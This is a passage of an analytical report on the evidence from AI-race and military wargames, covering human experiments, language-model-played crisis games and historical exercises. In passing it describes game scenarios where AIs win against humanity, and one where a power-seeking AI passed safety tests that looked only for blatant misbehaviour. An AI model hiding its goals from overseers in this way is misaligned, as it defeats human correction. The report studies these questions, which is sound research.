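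Something similar may have happened in Intelligence Rising when China's players acted against Taiwan mainly for its chips, a motive that a Western AI expert finds easy to understand. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and players who give it little weight may wrongly conclude that China would leave the island alone if it had plenty of chips.

Some designers invent countries for their games. Lakkaraju and Reddie say that the abstract countries in SIGNAL, an online wargame about nuclear weapons, reduce the effect of cultural stereotypes and role-playing. Players may still have a real country in mind. In a game that Schneider and colleagues ran, 59% of players said they had thought of a particular country, but their answers ranged from Pakistan to Venezuela and showed no pattern that would bias the results in one direction.

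Organisers who want to learn about China need to keep it in the game, but they could measure how much its name affects players' choices. Some groups could play against "China" and others against an unnamed rival with the same scores and history. Organisers could also give the same Chinese briefing to a team of China specialists and a team of AI researchers, then compare their moves before any facilitator ruled on them. If the AI researchers chose safety research much more often, mirror-imaging would be a likely explanation.

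### Two AI Futures games with opposite endings

One person has played the AI Futures Project's exercise at least twice, with very different results. In one game, the US government was much more competent and much more worried about AI than that player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other game, China's government was the cautious and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players behaved as the participants expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

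The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. Without a deal, it will probably win the race while accepting some risk of an AI takeover, so China should be happy with almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China has nothing comparable to offer an American government that isn't worried about a takeover. In the game, even countries with close economic ties to China, such as Brazil, refused to support its counterproposal for fear of opposing the United States.

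This is a plausible argument, and it would be just as plausible if nobody had played the game. The two games add little evidence for it because so much else differed between them:

- Both governments changed. In the second game China became more cautious, but the United States also became less cautious. The bad ending may have come from American recklessness, and a cautious China might have made matters slightly better than they would otherwise have been.
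- The AI's goals can change from game to game. In the second game the AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. American safety tests missed this because they looked mainly for blatant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway. With a kinder AI, the same governments might have had a happy ending.
- The players made different choices, and some of those choices may have been poor. One participant thought that China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more boldly, and wanted to try again. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left Beijing little time to recover from a slow start.

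Luck alone could easily produce opposite endings. If the AIs won half of all games whatever the governments did, two games would end differently half the time. Even if the AIs won 80% of games, two games would end differently 32% of the time.

To separate the two governments' effects, the organisers would need four versions of the game, in which both governments are cautious, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. They would also have to use the same AI goals in every version, or spread several sets of goals evenly across the versions, and have several groups play each one.

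### What four runs or 43 runs can show

Suppose an organiser runs a game four times and no team uses nuclear weapons. If the chance of nuclear use in each run is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For four runs, this is 5% when *r* is about 53%. Four runs without nuclear use are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a game in which teams use nuclear weapons in slightly more than half of runs. With 43 such runs, the upper bound on *r* falls to about 7%.

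The 7% figure assumes that the runs are independent, but the same three people facilitated all 43 games of Intelligence Rising. A facilitator who describes the option to delay deployment as a formality will probably do so in every game, which makes those games more alike. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation that ranges from 0, when games with the same facilitator are no more alike than any others, to 1, when they are identical.

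If each facilitator ran a third of the games, or about 14.3, and the correlation is 0.2, the standard correction divides the number of games by 1 + (14.3 − 1) × 0.2, or about 3.7. The 43 games then give about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 23%. Nobody has measured the correlation, so the table shows how much the bound depends on it.

| Correlation between games with the same facilitator | Equivalent number of independent games | Highest rate compatible with seeing no events |
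|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 41% |

These are rough figures, since the three facilitators also influenced one another.

Running more games with the same facilitators hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand games with three facilitators would give no more information than 15 independent games. Fifteen facilitators running three games each would give as much as about 32 independent games, and the bound would fall to 9%. An organiser with money for more sessions should probably spend it on training new facilitators, preferably ones who disagree with the current ones about how hard AI safety is.

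Comparing two versions of a game takes more runs than most people expect. Suppose that three of four games without a treaty end in war, but only one of four games with a treaty does. Even a difference this large could easily arise by chance. If the treaty made no difference, the four wars could have fallen among the eight games in 70 equally likely ways. In 17 of these, the games without a treaty have at least three of the wars, and in another 17 the games with a treaty do. The probability of a split at least this uneven is therefore 34 in 70, or 0.49. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want a probability below 0.05.

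With four games of each kind, only a perfect split (four wars against none) gives a p-value below 0.05, at 0.03. With three of each, even a perfect split gives 0.10. With 12 of each, nine wars against three, the split expected if the true rates were 75% and 25%, gives about 0.04. The two AI Futures games, one of each kind, could not have given a p-value below 0.05 whatever their outcomes.

### Experiments that change one thing

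A few researchers have run human wargames as experiments, repeating the same game with one feature changed and randomly assigning groups to the versions. Most of these games are about nuclear weapons or military crises, but they show what researchers can learn by running a game with many groups.

Schneider and colleagues' crisis game is one of the largest, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country whose border region was under threat. The organisers randomly gave some teams a cyber *exploit*, a secret way to stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons. They told others that the rival had such an exploit against them. The remaining teams were in both conditions or neither. Each team then wrote a response to the crisis and to a second, more violent one, choosing from 16 actions and explaining its plan. Nobody played the rival or decided the effects of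 the teams' actions, so every team faced the same two crises.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, vulnerability alone tended to make teams more careful, although many scholars had expected vulnerable teams to strike early for fear of losing their weapons. Some vulnerable teams, however, gave junior commanders or automatic systems the power to launch a nuclear attack. Teams with an exploit were more dangerous, because they believed it would work and built wider attacks around it. This fits RAND's Cyber Surprise, in which American players with access to Chinese networks wanted to use that access before they lost it.

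If the four groups had about 28 teams each, about nine of the 56 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons and none of the 56 without one did. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.003). The gap between 21% and 11% is only about six teams against three (p ≈ 0.47). The experiment therefore supports the claim that exploits raise the risk of nuclear use much better than any claim that also being vulnerable lowers that risk for teams with an exploit.

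Players also brought their own beliefs about technology into the game. In the second crisis, over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, even though the organisers had told them they didn't have one. Players in an AI exercise may likewise rely on their own beliefs about how well stolen models work or how soon AGI will arrive, even if the designer specifies these things in a briefing.

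Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) begins with two real events. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases also differed in ways other than the crew, much as the two AI Futures games differed in ways other than one government. So Lin-Greenberg gave national security practitioners the same story about a lost American aircraft and randomly varied whether it had a crew. He explained in War on the Rocks that the two sets of games were otherwise nearly identical.

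According to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, a report of a talk by the researcher who ran the games, no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate. A perfect split like this is convincing even with few teams, since four on each side would be enough for a statistically significant result on Fisher's exact test. The researcher also checked the result with a survey experiment on military officers. The games are weaker evidence of how far a crisis would go afterwards, because they ended with the team's plan for responding.

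The online wargame SIGNAL used non-professional players to get a larger sample. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 games with 1,275 players, recruited through a university laboratory at Berkeley, the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk and a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach). In each game, three players competed over five rounds to build towns and bases, gather resources and hold territory. Two of them had nuclear weapons. In 209 games, they had only large weapons that each destroyed six spaces on the map. In the other 216, they also had a small, precise weapon that destroyed one space and another that disabled infrastructure without destroying the land.

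The researchers tested whether these smaller weapons make nuclear use more likely. In a survey that gave people similar scenarios, they did. In the game, the effect was slight and not statistically significant, although both methods suggested that people use smaller weapons in place of larger ones. If players used nuclear weapons in about a third of games, some 210 games of each kind would reliably reveal only a difference of about 13 percentage points or more, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect.

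The gap between the survey and the game also means that the way researchers ask can affect the answer. A possible reason is that players, who spend hours in the invented crisis, may understand it better than survey respondents do. When Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their own game with a survey that used identical material, 97.5% of the players answered questions about the scenario correctly, but only 73% of the survey respondents did.

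The experiment closest to AI competition is a series of crisis games from early 2023, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. Players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a rival nuclear power, and the organisers randomly varied what the players knew about the rival's use of AI across its national security agencies. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. That is mildly reassuring about AI in military planning, but it doesn't show how the same people would react to a rival on the verge of AGI. Finding no observable effect is also weak evidence when a series is short. For example, a comparison of two groups of ten teams would usually miss a difference between rates of 30% and 60%.

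### Whether experts play differently

None of these experiments settles whether the type of player matters. Reddie (2024) lists "elite" versus "non-elite" play among the questions about choosing wargame players. In SIGNAL, most of the players' demographic characteristics had only slight, statistically insignificant links with nuclear use. This is useful evidence on differences within the general public, but few people who sign up for such a game will have advised a president.

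Schneider and colleagues had a much wider mix of players. They ran the game in places including the US Naval War College, MIT, Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and 56% of players had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts. An online version included a former head of state. Experts, students and ordinary citizens all used the exploit, but the researchers left a detailed study of expertise to others.

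The published data would make it difficult to study how expertise affects nuclear use. Each team decides as a group whether to use nuclear weapons, and a team could include people with different backgrounds. If half of the 115 teams counted as expert, each combination of expertise and condition would have only about 14 teams. If one group had no cases of nuclear use, the other would need about five for Fisher's test to show a significant difference. An experiment designed to study expertise would put experts and non-experts in separate teams.

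Expertise could matter in two ways. Officials might be more cautious than students in every version of a game, so the students' rate of attack would be too high but the effect of a treaty would be about the same. Or officials might respond differently to the treaty itself, for example because they have seen inspections fail. Then even a perfectly randomised experiment on students would misjudge the treaty's effect on governments.

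AI games involve diplomacy and technology, but few people know both how states bargain and what a training run can produce. Organisers could test whether players' expertise affects the results by putting diplomats in some games, AI researchers in others and a mixture in the rest. If the mixed groups behaved differently from both of the others, games played only by AI researchers would be a poor guide to a real cabinet, which would have technical advisers but probably not a president with technical expertise.

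### What reports should publish

Each report should give the nationality, profession and AI risk experience of each team's players, how the organisers recruited them, and whether they had played before. The breakdown by team matters because a game with three China specialists on the American team differs from one with all three on the Chinese team. Confidentiality makes this harder, but organisers can still describe their players. Schneider and colleagues collected no identifying information and still published their players' ages, nationalities and backgrounds. With only a dozen officials, organisers may have to use broad categories, since "former ambassador to Beijing" could identify someone.

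Organisers should also report every run, including uneventful and abandoned ones. The list of 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues published is a good start. A few more columns could have shown whether each game had a treaty, whether anyone broke it, whether anyone attacked and how the game ended. A one-page form that takes five minutes would probably have produced better evidence than the detailed form, which facilitators skipped more than half the time.

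A game's report should also include the facilitator's important rulings, with the odds, the dice roll and a one-sentence explanation, so that outside experts can check them. If a ruling decided the game, organisers could rerun the game from that point with a different ruling, which takes less time than playing a new one.

Organisers should report how many teams had the opportunity to take an action as well as how many took it. "Two of nine teams broke the treaty" is much more informative than "defections were common", and it lets other researchers combine results from different organisers' games. Organisers should choose the main events to count before play begins. If they compare two versions of a game on 20 kinds of event afterwards, they should expect about one difference to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, even if the versions are identical. They should also report unexpected events,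 labelled as ideas to test in the next series.

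## Games played by language models instead of people

A game with human players usually needs a new group for each run, because people who have played it before know what to expect. A language model starts each run with no memory of the last one and can finish hundreds of runs in hours. It can also write down its reasons on every turn. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) collected about 780,000 words of reasoning from 21 games between models, three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

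### How a model-played game works

Like a human player, a language model needs a role, possible moves, and a way to decide what the moves cause. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, supplied all of this as text. They invented eight nations, named them after colours, and gave each a history and goals loosely based on those of a real country. They told the model that it made military and foreign policy for one nation and that its actions would have real consequences, but not that this was a simulation.

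On each simulated day, the model playing each nation wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and could send messages. Each action changed quantities such as a nation's GDP and military capacity by fixed amounts, and a separate model, GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences for the next day's prompts. Adjudication combined fixed rules with a model acting as facilitator. Games lasted 14 days, partly because longer ones cost too much.

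Rivera and colleagues tested five models from 2023, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In each game, one model played all eight nations, so GPT-4, for example, only ever faced copies of itself. Those models are long out of date, but other researchers have reused the design.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly reran the game with one small model, Mistral-7B. They ran each version ten times and scored actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. With the original prompt, the average score per nation was 6.37. When they asked the model to think about de-escalation in its private reasoning, the average fell 57% to 2.76 and nuclear attacks disappeared. Lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls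 how randomly it picks its words, from 1 to almost zero cut the average by 48%.

Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and the main finding shrank by more than half. They conclude that users can manage escalation easily, so calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The result is less encouraging for anyone who wants a model to stand in for a government, because a small change in wording had such a large effect.

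### Experts and models in the same Taiwan crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares the decisions of people and language models in the same wargame. The 214 human players had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and were divided into 48 teams. Each team acted as senior officials advising the American president on a crisis near Taiwan in 2026. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are harassing an American carrier group, and its commander wants permission to switch on a new AI-enabled defence system that can choose targets and fire by itself. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

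The teams first set rules for using weapons. In the second move, they learned that the president had switched on the system whatever they had advised, and that it had killed Chinese militia members. They then planned a response. The organisers randomly varied the system's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o went through the same two moves. The researchers asked each model to predict how a team of six people would behave, write the team's discussion and then give the team's decisions. Each model played 80 games in the main comparison.

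| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts, out of 21 | Chance of aggressive actions in move two after de-escalatory ones in move one |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

"About as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the rates for an action that half the teams choose could differ by nearly 18 percentage points and still count as a match. Counting matches also treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 matched the experts most often, but it was more willing than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. When the researchers added the president's priorities to its briefing, including the one about avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 chose to fire in 17 percentage points more of its games.

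All three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also tended to let the AI system pick targets while a person decided whether to shoot. In the second move, all three were more likely than the experts to increase defence production.

The models matched the experts more closely in how they responded to changes in the scenario. China's posture changed the choices of the experts and all three models. The weapon's accuracy affected neither the experts nor the models, and the crew's training affected only GPT-3.5. A model may therefore predict which changes to a scenario matter even when it misjudges how often people choose each action. Three changes are too few to establish this, particularly since China's posture was the obvious one to react to.

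The simulated discussions were much less lifelike. The imaginary officials made short statements, usually agreed and seldom responded to one another, even when the researchers told the model to make them disagree more. In the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, the briefing slides for human players, the organisers ask teammates to cooperate and leave out rivalry between the services. The people therefore had less reason than usual to argue, but they still argued more than the models did.

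Lamparth and colleagues also described every member of some simulated teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath. This made no significant difference to the models' choices. Simulations with these models therefore couldn't show whether diplomats and AI researchers play differently.

### One committee of people and one of GPT-4

George Mason University's National Security Institute adapted the same Hoover scenario for a game in December 2023. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two American committees, one made up of people and one played by GPT-4 alone. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

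In this game, the people were more aggressive than GPT-4. They threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed broad sanctions and escorted ships through the Chinese blockade, while GPT-4 favoured high-level talks and defensive measures. China backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 it attacked the Kinmen and Matsu islands in preparation for invading Taiwan.

This doesn't show that toughness deters China. Each committee played once, and Americans played the Chinese team. The human committee had also privately decided not to use force to defend the islands, and the Chinese team wasn't fully separated from the committee's discussions. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge these problems and call for more rigorous games.

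The difference from Lamparth and colleagues' results may come partly from the task. They asked models to predict what a human team would do, whereas the George Mason study had GPT-4 act as the committee. A model might predict that American officials would be aggressive and still recommend caution. The two studies also compared models with different people, and a single committee can easily be more hawkish than most.

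GPT-4 was more useful as a source of ideas. It proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. GPT-4 left some questions unanswered, and the organisers did not repeat them, to keep the game realistic.

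### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, the same institute tried using a language model as the opponent. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from NATO countries faced a Russian drilling platform that had anchored, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia for five turns covering about 24 hours. Unlike CSIS's Red Kraken, it had no special training, only a structured prompt. According to Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the prompt gave weights to Russian institutions and penalised escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

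When Norway tried to board the platform, the model playing Russia sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage and began deniable underwater operations. The allies split over whether to keep pushing or hold back. An opponent that can divide an alliance is useful for training, even if it imitates Russia imperfectly.

The attachés and outside Russia experts thought that the model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, whereas Russia has often swung between restraint and sudden escalation. The model's restraint came largely from the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions in more detail than Vladimir Putin's temperament. Some participants also felt that the model kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. The prompt adjusted an institution's weight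 in response to events such as NATO's use of force, but only by 0.1 at a time.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's games rewarded escalation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model judged its rival's credibility, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took it knew this was an accident.

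At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95%). Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because accidents escalated its choices. No model used any of the eight options for giving ground. When models backed down, they only reduced the violence. In Schneider and colleagues' crisis game with people, at most 21% of teams in any condition used nuclear weapons, though the rules were quite different.

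The 95% figure is slightly high. It includes accidents and apparently every action from limited nuclear use upwards, even though two of the higher steps, a threat to destroy the rival's cities and a final warning, are threats rather than attacks.

Under the scoring rules, the side that chose the more violent action usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough won outright. Threats against cities counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules also rewarded using one first. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for civilian deaths. The models couldn't see the numbers attached to each option, but they saw the results of every turn and could learn that the game rewarded escalation.

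Some of the briefings also pushed the models toward using nuclear weapons. In one scenario, Payne told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction. In another, the briefing said that "all options must be considered" if the alternative was the end of the nation. A human team with these instructions might also have used nuclear weapons, and having some human teams play the same game would show how much the models themselves contributed to the outcome.

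GPT-5.2 provides the best evidence that the situation mattered. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline, and in all of its appearances in games with one. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made the model reluctant to escalate but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance, though he says that outsiders can't prove it. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including the two with the alarming briefings, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the change.

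Runner-up teams in Intelligence Rising also attacked near the end. But both games gave the loser nothing, so the shared behavior may come from the rules as much as from any similarity between people and models.

### Goals, menus or the models themselves

In a reply in War on the Rocks, another team describes a game in which models mostly avoided war. Two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute and set their own aims. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but found a way out of the crisis. In a second version, the team gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again found a way out, this time without demonstrations. In a third, the team told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

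The reply presents this as a challenge to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that models escalate because their training data contain much about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about de-escalation. It proposes that the game's objectives, rather than the model's disposition, drive escalation.

The team had only "a few runs each" of its three versions and says it can't distinguish between these explanations. Its game also differed from Payne's because the models had no assigned goals at first and could describe any move instead of choosing from a menu. The team doesn't know which difference mattered, but the third version suggests that goals did, because Red escalated there even without a menu.

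Other evidence shows that the model matters too. In Payne's alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. The training-data and objectives explanations are compatible, because a model's training could determine how much pressure it takes to make it escalate, while its objective determines how much pressure it faces.

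A direct test would combine two kinds of goal (chosen by the model or assigned), two kinds of move (picked from a menu or written as free text) and three models, making 12 versions. With 100 runs of each, researchers would have roughly a five in six chance of detecting a difference between a version with nuclear use in 30% of games and one with nuclear use in 50%. If the games were as long as Payne's, the 1,200 runs would produce about 45 million words. Researchers would probably need another model to read them, and would then have to check its judgements.

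### What more runs can and can't fix

Running a game many times reduces the uncertainty due to chance. Payne's 20 games out of 21 are compatible with a true rate between about 76% and almost 100%, and a few hundred more runs would narrow that range to a few percentage points. If an event never happened in 1,000 runs, its rate under those conditions would almost certainly be below about 0.3%, a precision that organisers of games with human players can't get near.

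However, the variation between runs of one model depends partly on temperature, a setting that the organisers choose. When Elbaum and Panter lowered it almost to zero, the range of escalation scores shrank from roughly 1–12 to 1–5. Human groups vary because their members know and want different things. A narrow spread between model runs therefore doesn't mean that real governments would be equally consistent.

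Repeating a game also does not correct a bias that every run shares. The War on the Rocks article compares such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes every reading too heavy no matter how often the steak is weighed. A facilitator who runs every game causes the same problem in a milder form. Adding models from other companies helps, but it helps less than it seems to if all the models learned from similar texts about the Cold War.

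Only a comparison with people can show whether models decide as officials would, and researchers need to repeat it as models change. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, the newest of the three models matched the experts on fewer actions than the other two did. Researchers could sensibly use models to try out many versions of a game, then use the scarce human sessions to test the few changes that seemed to matter. They would also have to vary the goals, the list of available actions and the wording, since any of these may change the result more than another thousand runs would.

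These studies all concern military crises. In a race to build AI, the important moves include funding safety research, hiding a project and breaking a treaty, which don't fit on a ladder from surrender to nuclear war. Payne's game separated announcements from actions, and that would be worth copying. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adapt. A treaty game could likewise compare a company's promises with the amount of research it does. Organisers would still have to decide how much a hidden breakthrough is worth and how likely inspectors are to find it, and the models might respond to those numbers as strongly as they did to Payne's scoring.

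## Past exercises compared with what later happened

Comparing an exercise's story with what later happened is worthwhile because the organiser's scoring rules cannot influence real events, but it is a weaker test of the exercise than it seems.

### Why a later event is a weak test

Suppose the runner-up in an AI race attacks the leader in 70% of runs in one series of games and in 30% of runs in another. If a real race then takes place and the runner-up attacks, someone who had trusted both series equally should now be 70% confident in the first, a modest rise from 50%. Four independent races that all ended in an attack would raise the figure to about 97%, but there are unlikely to be four.

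A long series of games will also include many unlikely events. If an event has a 3% chance of appearing in any one game, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 100 games will include it. If the event later happens in the real world, people retell the game that included it and forget the rest.

Some matches between the exercises and later events were likely to occur anyway. For example, Gruetzemacher pointed out to Axios that the disruptive elections in Intelligence Rising matched events in Washington in 2025. The game would have been wrong only if the new administration had kept its predecessor's AI policy, which few people expected. If the Democrats had held the White House, nobody would have counted the game's disruptive elections as a failed prediction.

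An exercise is also harder to check against later events if a government acted on it, because the government may have prevented the disaster, which would make the exercise look like a false alarm.

### The Naval War College and the Pacific war

The most famous example of exercises matching later events comes from the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, whose students fought imaginary wars against Japan in the 1920s and 1930s. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the real war, told student officers there in 1960 that so many people had played out the war in so many ways "that nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". He made an exception for the kamikaze attacks. An essay from the Hoover Institution, which traces the remark to that lecture, calls it part of a myth. Nimitz was also praising the college he had graduated from, and in a 1965 letter to its president,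 Charles L. Melson, he credited it with whatever success he had achieved in strategy and tactics.

*Winning a future war* (Friedman, 2017) examined all the surviving games of the senior course, which allows a fairer count. The games anticipated the general course of the war. In them, the American fleet had to cross the Pacific through islands that Japan controlled, while the Japanese side tried to wear it down with aircraft and submarines before any decisive battle. Players also came up with risky night torpedo attacks, which Americans later attributed to Japanese national character. The players were Americans with Japanese ships and bases, so the tactics must have come from the situation. Mirror-imaging does less damage when geography and the numbers of ships leave a side few good options, but an AI race constrains its players much less.

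The list of misses is long:

- No surviving game included the attack on Pearl Harbor, though one had submarines surprise the fleet at San Diego. The rules would probably have cost Japan several carriers if the defenders were alert, and the college taught players to weigh gains against losses. The omission was therefore partly built in.
- Nobody foresaw that carriers would replace battleships as the main ships of the fleet.
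- The games left out the coalition war that took American forces to Guadalcanal to defend Australia, and the German victories that opened Europe's Asian colonies to Japan.
- They included no large submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping.
- They gave players far more time to decide than a real battle would, which mattered in the night fighting around the Solomon Islands.
- They offered no insight into how Japan could be brought to surrender. In one game a carrier raided Tokyo, but nobody could judge the effect because nobody played the Japanese government.

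The changes the navy made because of its games are better evidence of the games' value than any resemblance between the games and the war. A 1933 game showed that a fleet sailing straight for the Far East without seizing bases on the way would fail, and Friedman doubts that the navy would otherwise have developed the craft and techniques for landing on defended islands. Games also showed that aircraft losses would be enormous and that bombs would often wreck carriers' flight decks. The navy set up programmes to train enough pilots and built decks that crews could repair quickly. It made these decisions before the war, and each has a plausible link to a particular finding.

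But the influence peaked between 1930 and 1934, when a former president of the college led the navy. The college then lost its place in his office, and the building programme of 1939–40 favoured battleships over carriers. Still, all but one of the navy's admirals at the start of the war were graduates of the college, and the Hoover essay argues that the games had their effect mainly through the officers they trained.

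Friedman calls the contribution of gaming enormous and perhaps decisive. His main comparison is with the British and Japanese navies, which had excellent officers but didn't think through a long Pacific campaign. Three navies are a small sample, however. Japan's navy also played wargames, and the three differed in many other ways, including how fast their shipyards could replace losses.

### Midway, Millennium Challenge and Crimson Contagion

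In May 1942, Japanese naval staff rehearsed their coming operations, including the attack on Midway. According to a post-war account by two Japanese officers, one of them an umpire at the rehearsal, dice rolls gave American land-based bombers nine hits and sank two Japanese carriers. The presiding admiral, Matome Ugaki, cut the hits to three, which saved one carrier. The other still sank but was put back into play for the next stage. A month later, Japan lost four carriers at Midway.

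The Japanese rehearsal for the Battle of Midway showed that American aircraft might catch the Japanese carriers while their planes were attacking the island. People usually tell it as the story of a warning that an admiral suppressed. But in the real battle the land-based bombers hit no carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Ugaki's estimate of three hits by the land-based bombers was therefore closer than the number the dice gave. His mistake was to treat the original ruling as a nuisance instead of asking what the fleet would do if it lost two carriers.

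Organisers also reversed a result in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise that combined live forces with simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who led the opposing side, sank much of the American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do, partly because live troops were waiting to train, and he gave up his command in protest. After these changes, the exercise could no longer show whether the American plan would survive that opponent. Commentators have since cited it as a prediction of the threat that cheap weapons pose to expensive warships, although a small boat had already crippled the destroyer USS Cole in 2000.

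Crimson Contagion looks more like a forecast. Between January and August 2019, the US health department and other federal and state agencies rehearsed their response to an influenza pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October, which reached the press in March 2020, described confusion about who was in charge, too little money and shortages of equipment. All three problems recurred with Covid-19. However, the country had drugs for influenza and an established way of making vaccines against it, and had neither for the new coronavirus. The three months or so between the draft and the first American case were too short to rebuild stocks of masks but probably long enough to settle who would lead. Even so, leadership of the response moved from the health department to the vice president in February 2020. The timing of the exercise is less remarkable than it seems, because governments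 and universities had rehearsed pandemics for years.

### Intelligence Rising after its first few years

When Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed their game in 2019 and 2020, they expected its technology tree to be a fairly accurate guide to the coming decades. But by 2024, they report "to our chagrin", the pace they had deliberately exaggerated was closer to reality than their own median estimates.

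The game's pace proved accurate, but its designers had never meant it as a forecast. The result mainly shows that their real forecasts were too slow. They point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress on the benchmark and computing questions that came due in 2024 or 2025.

The test also covers only four years, or two turns, of a game that usually lasts four to six turns. The claims that matter most for policy, about what rivals do when radically transformative AI is close, concern the last turns. The designers give only a general impression of the pace, without listing when each technology arrived in the game and in reality. Someone else could make that list from the players' 2020 briefing slides.

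The game's designers did not specifically anticipate ChatGPT, though the game did include sudden enthusiasm for AI products in general. That was a much easier prediction than a chatbot gaining a mass audience in 2022, because some AI product was likely to become very popular sooner or later. The designers admit that they were emotionally unprepared for ChatGPT even after years of running the game.

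The designers' clearest mistake was about which companies would lead. In 2019 they saw researchers gathering at DeepMind, which Alphabet owned, and built the game around large firms that attract talent because they already have it. Start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, but OpenAI and Anthropic later became leaders themselves. The designers were more accurate about concentration, since both companies needed much larger partners for money and computing power. They had included Microsoft on the assumption that its partnership with OpenAI would last.

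The mistake also affects how a game represents funding. Alphabet can pay for a race out of its own profits, while a start-up has to keep convincing investors and a cloud provider to back it. Those backers can push it to hurry and could also make it wait. A game without them leaves out people who might influence the decision to deploy.

Nobody has traced a government decision to Intelligence Rising. Its facilitators believe, based on conversations during and just after games, that players often leave with changed beliefs. If the Naval War College is a guide, any effect would come through the jobs players hold ten years later, which a questionnaire right after the game can't measure.

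### Robot Insurgency and the attack on Hugging Face

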